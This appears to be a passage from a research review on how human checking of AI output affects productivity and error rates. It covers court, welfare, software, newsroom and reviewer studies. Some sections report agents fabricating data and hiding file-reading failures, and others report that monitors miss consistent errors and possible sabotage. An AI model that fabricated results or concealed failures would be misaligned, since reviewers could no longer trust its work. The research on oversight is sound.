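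Most of the improvement came from fewer wrongful rejections of valid paperwork. In roughly 1,430 decisions, total errors fell from about 165 without AI to 90 with it, and wrongful rejections fell from about 145 to 75. Creditors with valid claims would therefore gain most, because they would have less paperwork to redo. Debtors would gain from the smaller fall in missed defects, each of which could lead to a judgment they shouldn't have to pay.

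Students who used the assistant caught most of its mistakes, but on several requirements they accepted a few wrong recommendations in cases that students without it had judged correctly. The gains from correct recommendations outweighed these losses.

Handling 30,000 requests a year at four minutes each takes about 2,000 hours. Saving 26%, the experiment's average, would free about 500 of them. But court staff are more experienced than the students and already work faster, so they may save less. They might also come to trust the assistant too much over months of use. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study with the court.

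Unaided students rejected 8 of 11 cases with major defects, and students with AI rejected 9. In a sample of 92 real requests, the court had rejected none, though six had major defects. All the students had a checklist and extra time, which may explain some of the difference between them and the court, and a court could provide both without AI.

### A simulation of food-aid checks

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps low-income households in the United States buy food. Its payment error rate is the amount overpaid or underpaid, as a share of all benefits. Under a 2025 law, states with a rate of 6% or more will have to pay part of the benefits from October 2027, which could cost some of them over a billion dollars a year.

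*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates three ways to find errors before payment. In the first, a statistical model ranks cases by risk, and reviewers search the riskiest. In the second, a language model reads each file and flags specific discrepancies, such as wages that don't match a pay stub. The third combines the two, and reviewers check the flags first, then search unflagged cases in order of risk.

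No AI system read any files in this study. Chohlas-Wood took real errors from government records and assumed how often AI would flag them and reviewers would correct them:

- The AI flags 80% of the errors that are visible in the file, and 80% of its flags are right.
- A reviewer takes five minutes to check a flag and corrects 80% of the real errors flagged.
- Without a flag, checking one part of a case, such as earned income, takes ten minutes and has a 50% chance of correcting the errors there.

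Suppose there are 100 visible errors. The AI flags 80 of them and adds 20 false flags. Reviewers spend about eight hours on the 100 flags and correct 64 errors, or one every eight minutes. In an ordinary search, if one in five of the parts checked contains an error, reviewers need 100 minutes per correction.

Of the 49 jurisdictions in the simulation, 27 started at or above 6%. Combined review brought 26 of them below that level, compared with 25 for risk ranking and 19 for AI flags alone. Where risk ranking and combined review both got below 6%, risk ranking typically cost seven times as much. Review generally cost far less than the smallest penalty a state would otherwise pay. These costs cover only the reviewers' time, at $40 an hour before the federal government contributes a quarter. They exclude building the system and correcting the errors.

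The results change as follows when one assumption changes:

| Assumption | Jurisdictions that reach the target, AI flags alone | Jurisdictions that reach the target, combined review |
|---|---|---|
| Main assumptions | 19 | 26 |
| Reviewers correct 60% of flagged errors | 17 | 24 |
| Reviewers correct 100% of flagged errors | 21 | 27 |
| AI flags 60% of visible errors | 17 | 25 |
| AI flags 100% of visible errors | 21 | 27 |

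When reviewers rely on AI flags alone, it makes no difference whether the AI or the reviewer misses an error. If the AI flags 60% of visible errors and reviewers correct 80% of those, 48% are corrected, and swapping the two rates gives the same result. In combined review, a failed correction does more harm than a missed flag, because an unflagged case can still get an ordinary search, while a flagged case gets no further check.

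The AI cannot detect errors that leave no trace in the file, such as missing wages from a job the applicant never mentioned. Six of the 27 jurisdictions therefore stay above 6% even when the AI flags every visible error and reviewers correct 80% of them. Under the main assumptions, Massachusetts could not reach the target with AI flags alone.

The simulation is optimistic in other ways. It never varies the share of flags that are right. If only one flag in five were right, the same 80 correct flags would come with 320 false ones, and each correction would take 31 minutes instead of eight. The simulation also assumes that reviewers never change a correct payment to a wrong one. The public data leave out ineligible households, so most states start with a lower error rate than their official one, which makes the target easier to reach. Chohlas-Wood did test ordinary searches that succeed 80%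 of the time instead of 50%. Risk ranking then cost 2.8 times as much as combined review, instead of seven times as much.

### Predicting fault and checking documents

Smart Check estimated whether a person's application deserved suspicion. The debt assistant checked whether a file met a stated requirement, and a reviewer could check its answer against the page it cited. Smart Check could also show which facts had raised a score, but a fact such as a large number of past addresses is not evidence of an error in the application, so an employee still had to look for one.

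Developers can also get reliable labels more easily for debt claims than for welfare checks. Several people can check the same debt file and compare their answers, but someone has to investigate a welfare applicant to learn whether they have hidden income. A model trained only on past suspects reflects how officials chose them.

Predicting fault doesn't always require such data. The SNAP risk model learned from the random samples of households that auditors examine every month. Amsterdam could in principle have investigated a random sample too. But if 3% of applications were fraudulent, 1,000 random investigations would find about 30 cases and disturb about 970 people who had done nothing wrong.

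Document checks catch a narrower range of errors. The debt assistant can find a missing contract, but it can't detect false papers that are consistent with one another, and a defendant who never responds won't point out that they are false. A risk model can direct reviewers to files that may be missing something, which is why combined review did better in the SNAP simulation than AI flags alone.

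The consequences of a false flag also differ across these cases. In the debt experiment, a wrong recommendation wasted a reviewer's time or led to a wrong decision about one requirement. In Amsterdam, a wrong flag that got past the first employee could lead to a home visit and a late payment for someone who needed the money. False flags in food-aid checks could cause similar delays if reviewers responded by asking for more documents, but Chohlas-Wood's simulation doesn't measure those delays.

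## Checking time in software and office work

By April 2026, one software company labelled about 90% of its proposed code changes as written by AI, and each of its reviewers had twice as many changes to check as in early 2025. Output per developer had also doubled. Researchers have measured gains like these more thoroughly than errors. Their results suggest that checking usually uses up part of the time AI saves, and occasionally all of it.

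### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set engineers the goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests they merged each month. A pull request is a proposed code change, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it into the shared version.

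The researchers studied records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The typical change also became longer, so developers had not reached the target by splitting up their work. The researchers compared developers before and after they started using AI, and with colleagues in the same months, and found a rise to about 1.5 times the earlier rate. The rest of the doubling happened across the whole company at once, and it isn't possible to tell from the data how much of it came from AI.

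The company also hired or assigned more reviewers, but not enough to keep up. These figures, worked out from the published shares, show what happened to every 100 pull requests of early 2025:

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89 | 211 |
| Given a written comment by a person | 39 | 65 |
| Reviewed by nobody | 11 | 99 |

The number of changes that no person reviewed therefore rose about ninefold. AI reviewers examined 84% of all changes by the end, up from 19%. Human reviewers coped mainly by approving more changes without comment, and the median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month.

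AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month. The company's monthly bill for its main AI coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months.

### What reverted changes can reveal

A revert is a change that undoes an earlier one, often because it broke something. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly as AI use grew. He et al. estimate that, by April 2026, AI users were making 1.8 times as many changes as before and 1.4 times as many reverts. By this measure, each developer made more errors in total, although a smaller share of changes contained one.

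A count of reverts includes only the errors that somebody noticed and chose to undo. Developers can also repair a mistake with another change, and bug fixes rose 2.6-fold, faster than changes in general. Without records of what each fix was for, the researchers couldn't tell whether developers were repairing new AI-written code or old defects. They found that in the one or two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature.

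Some errors take much longer to appear, such as a security hole or code that is hard to modify a year later. People may also notice fewer errors when they read less of the code, much as hospitals record no sepsis in patients whose doctors never suspected it. He and colleagues therefore conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they don't rule out a gradual decline.

Open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, have had similar results. According to *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026), bug-fix commits (saved sets of edits that fix bugs) rose by 13.3% just after projects adopted AI coding agents, though the increase could be due to chance. The number of issues labelled as bugs hardly changed.

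Gaps in training data should cause more mistakes in little-used programming languages, and in private code that depends on tools absent from that data. None of these studies tested this directly by giving AI the same tasks in common and rare languages and counting the wrong results. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) analysed 302,600 AI-written commits from public projects, but only commits that changed code in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript, three of the most widely used languages.

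He and colleagues did study private code. AI raised output by 44% in repositories (collections of project code) created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the smaller increase could be due to chance. The gain may be smaller in older repositories because their code is less like the model's training data, but that code also uses older technology, and a smaller gain in output doesn't necessarily mean more errors. The newer repositories are also private, so the gain there shows that AI can be useful on code it hasn't seen in training.

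### Why more code produces few extra releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing and managing code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier. Developers who used every generation of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180% more commits. But they worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases (versions packaged for users).

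The researchers explain the difference with a model in which each stage of the work combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, such as reviewing or testing. If AI multiplies the output of one stage by A and human effort stays the same, the next stage's output is multiplied by

[0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25]^(−1/3).

The researchers chose the values in this formula to fit the results for autocomplete, which raised the number of lines of code by 228%. With A = 3.28, the formula gives 1.54, a predicted increase of 54% in the number of files changed, close to the 51% they observed. The result never exceeds 1.59, however large A becomes, because people still have to do their part. The increase then shrinks at each later stage. Agents do better than the formula predicts, probably because they also help with some of those stages.

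The model is deliberately simple, and something other than errors could cause its human bottleneck. Releases are also a poor measure of errors, because one release can contain a single change or thousands, and a team may delay it to fix bugs, wait for a marketing campaign or add another feature.

App store data give a little more information about quality. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before spring 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but total use of new apps didn't rise. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the additional apps were worse or people didn't find them. Their data also leave out software that companies write for their own use.

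### Timing developers with and without AI

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, ran a randomised trial from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, including the time developers spent checking its work. The developers had expected AI to make them faster.

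A larger experiment with newer tools began in August 2025. For developers who had taken part in the first trial, METR (2026) estimated that tasks took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For new recruits the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the data and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall, and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

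These estimates are probably too low. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, report that more developers were declining to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, so those who benefit most from it may be missing from the data. The researchers also had trouble timing developers who ran several agents at once. But a refusal to work without AI doesn't prove that it saves time, since developers in the first trial misjudged its effect.

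METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a later pilot in which every participant used AI, either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants had eight hours of active work to make a program for training AI models run faster. The Fable 5 users took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 users achieved in eight. This is strong evidence of progress between models, but it can't show how much time AI saves because no group worked unaided. Checking a program's running time is also much easier than checking most work.

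### Handing over a step or a whole task

In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) recorded 48 freelancers working on 16 office tasks, such as checking attendance records, predicting share prices and designing a logo. The freelancers could use any tools they liked. Those who used AI for particular steps, without changing how they normally worked, were 24.3% faster. Those who handed over whole tasks were 17.7% slower, mostly because they spent time checking and debugging the results.

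The study didn't assign people to these ways of working, so the groups may have differed in skill or in the tasks they did. The groups were also small, since only a quarter of the recorded activities involved AI.

The researchers gave the same tasks to AI agents working alone. The agents took at least 88% less time than people and cost at least 90% less, but their work was worse. Some made up data to produce a plausible result. Others couldn't read a file they had been given and looked for a different one without making the problem clear. Such mistakes take time to find because the finished document looks complete, so a reviewer has to go back to the original files.

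If a person needs an hour for a task, an agent that takes 88% less time finishes in about seven minutes. The person can then spend up to 53 minutes checking and repairing the result before losing the time saving. The agents in this study used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may need less checking.

### When to stop checking

Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at the Georgia Institute of Technology, calls this extra work the verification burden. In an essay reprinted by the Kansas Press Association as *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), she argues that the burden comes from being responsible for work that a machine has partly done.

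Feigh also argues that checking has no obvious end. People can usually tell when something they are writing is good enough, but people checking AI output "do not know whether an error exists" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors*). If they find no error, they can't tell whether there is none or they missed it. Many people avoid the problem by not checking. In a survey by Lockey and Gillespie (2025), in *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work*, 66% of employees who used AI at work had relied on its output without evaluating it.

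Wilkins goes further and claims that errors are erasing AI's productivity gains altogether. A survey of 3,200 employees by the software company Workday suggests a smaller loss, with rework using up nearly 40% of the time AI had saved. But this figure is based on employees' own estimates, and people can misjudge how much time AI saves them.

Checking can be quick for someone who already knows the right answer. Trattner (2026), in *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*, describes the regional newspaper Bergens Tidende, where AI writes a short version of each finished story. The reporter who wrote the story checks the short version, and then an editor checks it too. According to the newspaper's development editor, the reporter needs between a few seconds and two minutes, and the editor another minute or two. A reporter takes three to five minutes to write the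 short version by hand.

If editors would also check a handwritten version, and a reporter typically spends one minute checking an AI version instead of four minutes writing one, using AI for 15 to 20 stories a day would save 45 to 60 minutes. About one AI version in ten needs a fix, usually for clumsy grammar or a missing main point. At two and a half minutes of checking per story, that is 25 minutes of checking for every version fixed.

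At Norway's largest newspaper, VG, a second AI model checks suggested headlines and other details before a journalist sees them. In October 2026, the second model rejected about one in six of the first model's attempts across all the newsrooms that use this system. None of the newsrooms had measured how long its checks took. Bergens Tidende and the group that owns both newspapers also help fund Trattner's research centre.

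### How faster drafts can lengthen the wait

People who check AI output often have other work waiting, and a long repair delays all of it. A queue can also form when too many requests arrive together, as happened to Waymo's remote staff during the San Francisco blackout. In *Queue & AI*, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) use the mathematics of queues to work out when AI shortens the average wait and when it lengthens it.

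In their example, one team handles tasks that arrive at random. By hand, a task takes an hour on average, with little variation. With AI, the team spends 30 minutes reviewing each draft. In 85% of cases, no further work is needed. In the other 15%, an error escapes review and comes back later as a repair that takes 2 hours and 20 minutes on average. The average human time per task is therefore

30 + 0.15 × 140 = 51 minutes,

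nine minutes less than by hand. How long a new task waits before the team starts on it also depends on how much these times vary:

average wait = λ × (average of squared times) / (2 × (1 − λ × average time)).

Here λ is the number of tasks that arrive per hour, and all times are in hours. Squaring makes a four-hour repair count 16 times as much as a one-hour task. The extra weight suits a queue because a longer repair delays more arriving tasks and delays each of them for longer. The average squared time is 1.10 by hand and 1.63 with AI.

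Suppose one task arrives every two hours, half of what the team can handle by hand. The average wait by hand is 0.5 × 1.10 / (2 × 0.5) = 0.55 hours, or 33 minutes. With AI it is 0.5 × 1.63 / (2 × 0.575) = 0.71 hours, or about 42 minutes. The last column of this table uses the same formula but assumes that errors escape in 20% of tasks:

| Share of the team's capacity by hand | Wait by hand | Wait with AI, 15% of tasks return | Wait with AI, 20% of tasks return |
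|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.6 hours | 0.7 hours | 1.0 hours |
| 76% | 1.7 hours | 1.7 hours | 3.0 hours |
| 90% | 5.0 hours | 3.1 hours | 7.2 hours |

In Bartolucci and Vivo's example, AI lengthens the wait when the team works below about 76% of capacity and shortens it above that. The nine minutes saved on each task matter more when the team has almost no spare time.

The result near full capacity is sensitive to the error rate. If 20% of tasks return, the average task still takes only 58 minutes, but the wait at 90% of capacity rises from five hours to more than seven. AI then shortens the wait only above about 96% of capacity. If more than about 21% return, AI takes more human time per task than working by hand, and the wait is longer at every level of capacity.

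Tasks can wait longer and still finish at about the same time. At half capacity in the original example, waiting and working together take 1.55 hours by hand and 1.56 hours with AI. AI adds at most about a minute to this total at any workload. It adds much more if 20% of tasks return, bringing the total at half capacity to almost two hours.

Busy reviewers may also check less. In the model, it is worth checking a draft only if its chance of containing an error is above

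cost of delay / (effectiveness of review × cost of a missed error).

An extra hour of review delays the tasks behind it, and that delay does more harm as the queue grows. In one example, a larger share of risky drafts makes the team so busy that the threshold for checking a draft rises from an 11% chance of error to 33%. Reviewers then let through drafts with a 25% chance of error that they would have checked in quieter times. The rise in approvals without comment at the company studied by He and colleagues fits this prediction, although reviewers may also have trusted the code more or relied on the AI reviewers.

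The rule also answers Feigh's question about when to stop, but only for someone who knows how likely an error is and what it would cost, which is hard to find out in most offices. The queue model also treats the team as a single group and assumes that careful review makes errors rarer but no easier to repair. If review catches the worst errors first, AI will do better than the model predicts. If customers or another department make the repairs, AI will look better than it is. Bartolucci and Vivo's numbers are illustrative and were not measured in a workplace.

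### What would count against the claim

The claim that checking cancels the gain would be wrong for a given kind of work if review and later repairs together took less time than doing the work by hand and left no more errors. In the queue example, they take less time as long as fewer than about 21% of tasks return. Saving time is not enough by itself, because a team can always save time by missing errors.

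A convincing test would assign similar tasks at random to people with and without AI. It would record everyone's time for months, including time other teams spent on repairs. Inspectors who didn't know which work had involved AI would then look for errors in a random sample from both groups. If the group with AI took less total time and made no more errors, that would refute the claim for that kind of work. Saving time on first drafts but not overall would support it.

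The experiment with debt-collection files is evidence against a general version of the claim. Law students with an AI assistant took about a quarter less time, including their checks, and made fewer errors. The experiment didn't measure the consequences of mistakes found later. METR's 2025 trial is evidence for the claim, but only for experienced developers using the tools of early 2025.

Coding studies could get closer to an answer without a new trial. For example, the company in He and colleagues' study could ask engineers to inspect a random sample of the changes that nobody reviewed, along with a sample from before it adopted AI. Comparing the defects per change would show whether quality had fallen, and timing the inspections would show how much time it would take to go back to reviewing every change.

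## Whether human reviewers catch AI errors

Many of these workplaces rely on people to correct the AI, but few have measured how often people do so. Experiments can measure this because the researchers already know the right answers. In a large study from October 2026, people with AI help correctly answered about a fifth of the questions the AI got wrong, while people without help correctly answered more than a third of them.

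### Where people and models make different mistakes

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected 35,613 judgements on 3,957 questions from 416 people recruited online. Many questions were about supervising AI, such as whether a chatbot's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse a task. Others tested reasoning, facts or cultural knowledge. Three people answered each question in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the group's answer.

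Without help, people were right on 62.5% of the questions, and Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 65.3%. They often failed on different questions, as these shares, worked out from the published figures, show:

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

The researchers call the 12.7% the opportunity, because taking the people's answer on those questions would correct the model's error. They call the 15.5% the risk, because doing so there would replace a right answer with a wrong one. Picking the right answer whenever either side had it would score 65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0%. This is the upper limit on what choosing between the two can achieve, and no real system can reliably reach it without already knowing the answers.

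The limit depends on how much the errors overlap. If people and Sonnet had made errors independently, both would have been wrong on 13% of the questions (0.375 × 0.347) instead of 22%. The errors of two AI models overlap even more. On the test questions, a perfect chooser between Sonnet and Google's Gemini 3 Flash would score 74.9%, while a perfect chooser between people and either model would score 78–79%. A second model is therefore a weaker check than a group of people, much as a second AI weather model is a weaker check than a physics-based one.

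These percentages don't apply to everyday work. The researchers chose tasks on which a model scored below 70% in screening, because a model that is nearly always right leaves little to correct. They also accepted datasets in which up to 10% of the reference answers might be wrong, so some answers counted as errors may have been correct.

### What changed when people had AI help

Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of help. In one, raters saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short reason but no indication of Sonnet's confidence. In the other, Gemini divided the question into smaller ones, answered the ones it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

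| Share of questions people got right | Without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested answers from Sonnet: all questions | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Questions Sonnet got right | 76% | 84% |
| Questions Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Smaller questions from Gemini: all questions | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Questions Gemini got right | 78% | 89% |
| Questions Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Sonnet's suggestions hardly changed people's overall accuracy, but they did change which questions people got wrong. Per 1,000 questions, people gave about 48 more right answers where Sonnet was right and about 56 fewer where it was wrong. Because people now repeated more of Sonnet's mistakes, the accuracy possible by always picking the right answer when either the person or Sonnet had it fell from 78.0% to about 72%.

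The 36.7% is the share of Sonnet's errors that an independent answer would have corrected. It isn't strictly a catch rate, because people working without help never saw Sonnet's answer.

The researchers call these comparisons observational. They collected each condition in a separate online study, and their records don't establish that they assigned raters at random, so differences between the groups of raters could explain part of the change. On two knowledge tests, people also got help from weaker versions of the models, which couldn't search the web as the versions in the comparison could. On one of these tests, Sonnet's suggestions lowered people's accuracy by 26.3 points. On a test about bias and fairness, both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points.

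Raters often overlooked a right answer on the screen. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another on the list was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on questions about deception and 16% on questions about which of two replies a user had preferred. In the cultural quiz, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the smaller questions, so raters were mostly reviewing its work.

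In one example, an AI trading agent bought shares after an insider tip and then mentioned the tip in its report to a manager. The reference answer was "not deceptive", and all three unaided raters agreed. All three raters who saw Sonnet's suggestions answered "deceptive", but they were less confident than the unaided raters, so they seem to have followed the suggestion despite doubting it.

AI help doesn't always have this effect. Law students who checked debt claims with an AI assistant made fewer errors than those who worked without one, perhaps because each recommendation linked to the page that would confirm or refute it. The radiologists who received wrong suggestions about mammograms had no such page to check.

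### Why confidence misses systematic errors

Selective review usually depends on the model's confidence. One common way to measure confidence is to ask the model the same question several times and count how often its answers agree. This works well for random errors, because a model that gives a particular wrong answer 30% of the time will give it five times in a row only 0.2% of the time.

Reviewing only the cases where a model's repeated answers disagree works badly for systematic errors, because the training data that causes these errors also makes them consistent. Suppose a model learned from graders who missed bruises on dark red apples, and now calls a bruised dark apple "sound" 95% of the time. If the model is asked five times about each apple, all five answers will be "sound" for 77% of these apples (0.95⁵), and a reviewer who checks only disagreements won't see them.

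Shi and colleagues found errors that fit this description. On 39 unsafe robot tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer five times while all three people gave the right one. The routing rule chose the side whose answers were more consistent and broke ties in favour of the AI, so it kept Sonnet's answer each time. Gemini had 18 such cases. The researchers also tested a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, on transcripts of AI agents that might be sabotaging their task. The model gave five identical answers on 62% of the transcripts, and the consistency of its answers predicted whether they were right little better than chance (AUC 0.56). These results don't prove that the training data caused the errors, but they show that a model can repeat a wrong answer consistently enough to escape review.

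The researchers tested 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures, ways of adjusting those measures, and pairings of people with a model. For each combination, they used the result from the routing rule that did best on the test questions, which biases the results in the method's favor. The average result was still 0.3 points lower than giving every question to the people or every question to the model, whichever did better.

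Some combinations did help. Across all the test questions, the best rule for choosing between Sonnet and people without help scored 68.0%, one point more than Sonnet alone. A perfect chooser would have gained 12 points. The rules failed in several ways:

- One rule learned to choose Gemini every time, so it missed all 418 questions that people had right and Gemini had wrong.
- With Sonnet, the same kind of rule sent people 83 more questions than a simple comparison of confidence did. This corrected 17 errors and introduced 16.
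- On tests of deception and unsafe actions, three different rules all missed the same 59% or so of the available corrections. On the other tests they jointly missed only 3–4%.

Even when low confidence identifies a model's errors, reviewers who see the model's answers may fail to correct them. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, examined 122 questions on which a model had low confidence, 76 of which it got wrong. Seeing the model's top two answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points on the questions the model got right, but by only 5.3 points on those it got wrong, a gain that could be due to chance. In the trading example, Sonnet's confidence was also low enough for a router to send the question to a person, but only a person who hadn't seen Sonnet's suggestions would have corrected the answer.

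The quality of a system's confidence measure also affects how many of its outputs people need to review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems, tested in *READY or Not*, whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its outputs and the other 29.6%.

### People who keep an AI's bias

People can keep making an AI's errors after they stop using it. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked participants to imagine they were doctors diagnosing an invented disease by judging whether dark or light cells were more common in pictures of tissue. A simulated AI gave advice on the first 60 pictures and was wrong on ten, always those with one particular mix of colours. Participants then classified 25 more pictures without the AI.

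The researchers tested two kinds of warning in three experiments with 616 people in total. These are the error rates on pictures with the mix of colours that the AI got wrong:

| Experiment and group | While the AI gave advice | After it was off |
|---|---|---|
| 1: no information about errors | 29% | 19% |
| 1: told that 80% of advice is correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1: told that 20% of advice is wrong | 13% | 7% |
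| 2: no warning | 30% | 28% |
| 2: general warning that AI can be biased and wrong | 17% | 14% |
| 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3: the same general warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3: never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

The third experiment has the most useful comparison because it includes people who never had AI advice. These people found the task easy and made errors on about 3% of the 60 pictures, while people with the AI made errors on about 6%. The AI therefore added errors overall, even though people rejected about two-thirds of its wrong advice. People who had used the AI also tended to follow its bias when they later classified new pictures that had equal numbers of dark and light cells and so no right answer.

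The evidence for warnings is mixed. The general warning clearly reduced errors in the second experiment, but in the third it made no significant difference while the AI was giving advice. Once the AI was off, unwarned participants made significantly more errors than people who had never used it, while warned participants did not. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning protected people from inheriting the bias. However, the third experiment did not find a clear difference between the warned and unwarned groups, which would have been stronger evidence. In the first experiment, the "20% wrong" message worked better than no information only in the second half of the pictures shown with AI advice, and its advantage over the "80% correct" message could be due to chance.

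People may need to know where an AI fails more than how often. The uninformed group in the first experiment estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, the closest of any group to the true 17%, but made the most errors. None of the warnings identified the mix of colours to watch for.

### Assistants that are always wrong

The tissue task was easy enough for people to see the AI's mistakes. When people can't judge the answer themselves, they may not notice that an assistant is always wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, November 2026) used 30 two-choice questions about science, logic, probability and general facts. The questions were hard enough that students in a trial run averaged 47%, slightly worse than guessing.

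Participants answered all 30 questions, then discussed five of them with an AI chatbot. The researchers instructed the chatbot to argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never. Only some participants learned the right answer after each conversation.

| How often the chatbot persuaded people | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with a record of being right | 67% | 38% |
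| Chatbot with a record of being wrong | 21% | 48% |

People's trust in chatbots started high and fell only when they had evidence of errors. Feedback helped them learn which chatbots to trust, but without it, a chatbot gained no advantage from having been right before. Chatbots were more persuasive than human advisers in the experiment that compared them (83% against 65%).

A true argument was more persuasive than a false one only when people were already very confident in their own answer. This matters for reviewers who hope to recognise a wrong answer by its weak reasoning. But the experiment was a severe test, because the researchers told the chatbots to defend false answers and chose questions that most people find confusing. A specialist reviewing work in a familiar field should do better.

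### Rare errors are easier to miss

People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an early experiment in which people searched pictures for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the pictures had one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, the effect also occurs in trained radiologists and airport security staff, and it is hard to reduce.

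Inattention seems to be an important reason people miss rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked the attention of 60 people as they searched pictures, either 10% or 50% of which had a target, and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering.

A more accurate AI makes fewer errors, so each remaining one becomes a rarer target. If the rates from the early search experiment applied to AI output, the results would be:

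| AI's error rate | Errors reviewers miss | Errors left per 1,000 outputs | Outputs checked per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 35 | 2 |
| 1% | 30% | 3 | 143 |

Far fewer errors remain with the more accurate AI, even counting those that reviewers miss. But each correction takes about 70 times as many checks as with the less accurate AI. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that verifying highly accurate output can therefore take more work than verifying less accurate output. It adds that total harm also depends on volume. If AI helps companies submit three times as many applications to a regulator, and better screening halves the regulator's error rate, the number of harmful approvals still rises by half.

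Paying reviewers to check carefully also becomes more expensive as AI errors become rarer. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) considers a reviewer whose pay depends on whether the final output is right. If careful checking raises the catch rate from zero to 70%, it raises accuracy by seven percentage points when the AI errs in 10% of cases, but by only 0.7 points when it errs in 1%. In the second case, a careful reviewer earns almost the same bonuses as one who approves everything. If a careful check takes effort that the reviewer values at 14 cents, the bonus for each right output must be at least $2 in the first case and $20 in the second. The paper proves that when pay depends only on accuracy, the necessary payment grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero.

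### What the older experiments found on average

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 to test whether people and AI together usually outperform either alone, as researchers once hoped. It measures differences in Hedges' g, the gap between two groups in standard deviations.

People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were more accurate than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was more accurate.

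Vaccaro and colleagues cite one set of experiments that illustrates the difference. People were better than the AI at identifying birds (81% against 73%), and together they reached 90%. People were worse than the AI at spotting fake hotel reviews (55% against 73%), and together they reached 69%, making fewer errors than people alone but more than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI.

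These averages come from older AI systems, and in more than 95% of the combinations a person made the final decision. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers and found a possible reason for the poor results. Only ten included conditions in which people learned the right answer after each case. With this feedback, people and AI together scored 0.12 above the better of the two alone, and without it they scored 0.17 below, although either difference could be due to chance. Explanations seemed to help only alongside feedback. Studies with both averaged 0.30 above the better of the two alone, while studies with explanations but no feedback averaged 0.31 below. None of the papers varied feedback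 within an experiment, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern.

### Which remedies have measured effects

The evidence is strongest for quick feedback. One of Jones and colleagues' experiments varied feedback and the chatbot's accuracy together, and people learned to distrust the inaccurate chatbot only when they had feedback. But many workplaces can't provide feedback quickly. A breast screening programme may not learn about a missed cancer for two years. Feedback on random cases may also lead reviewers to trust the AI too much on unusual ones. If 2% of cases are unusual, a reviewer who gets feedback on 50 cases will see about one unusual case, and the other 49 will mostly show that the AI can be trusted.

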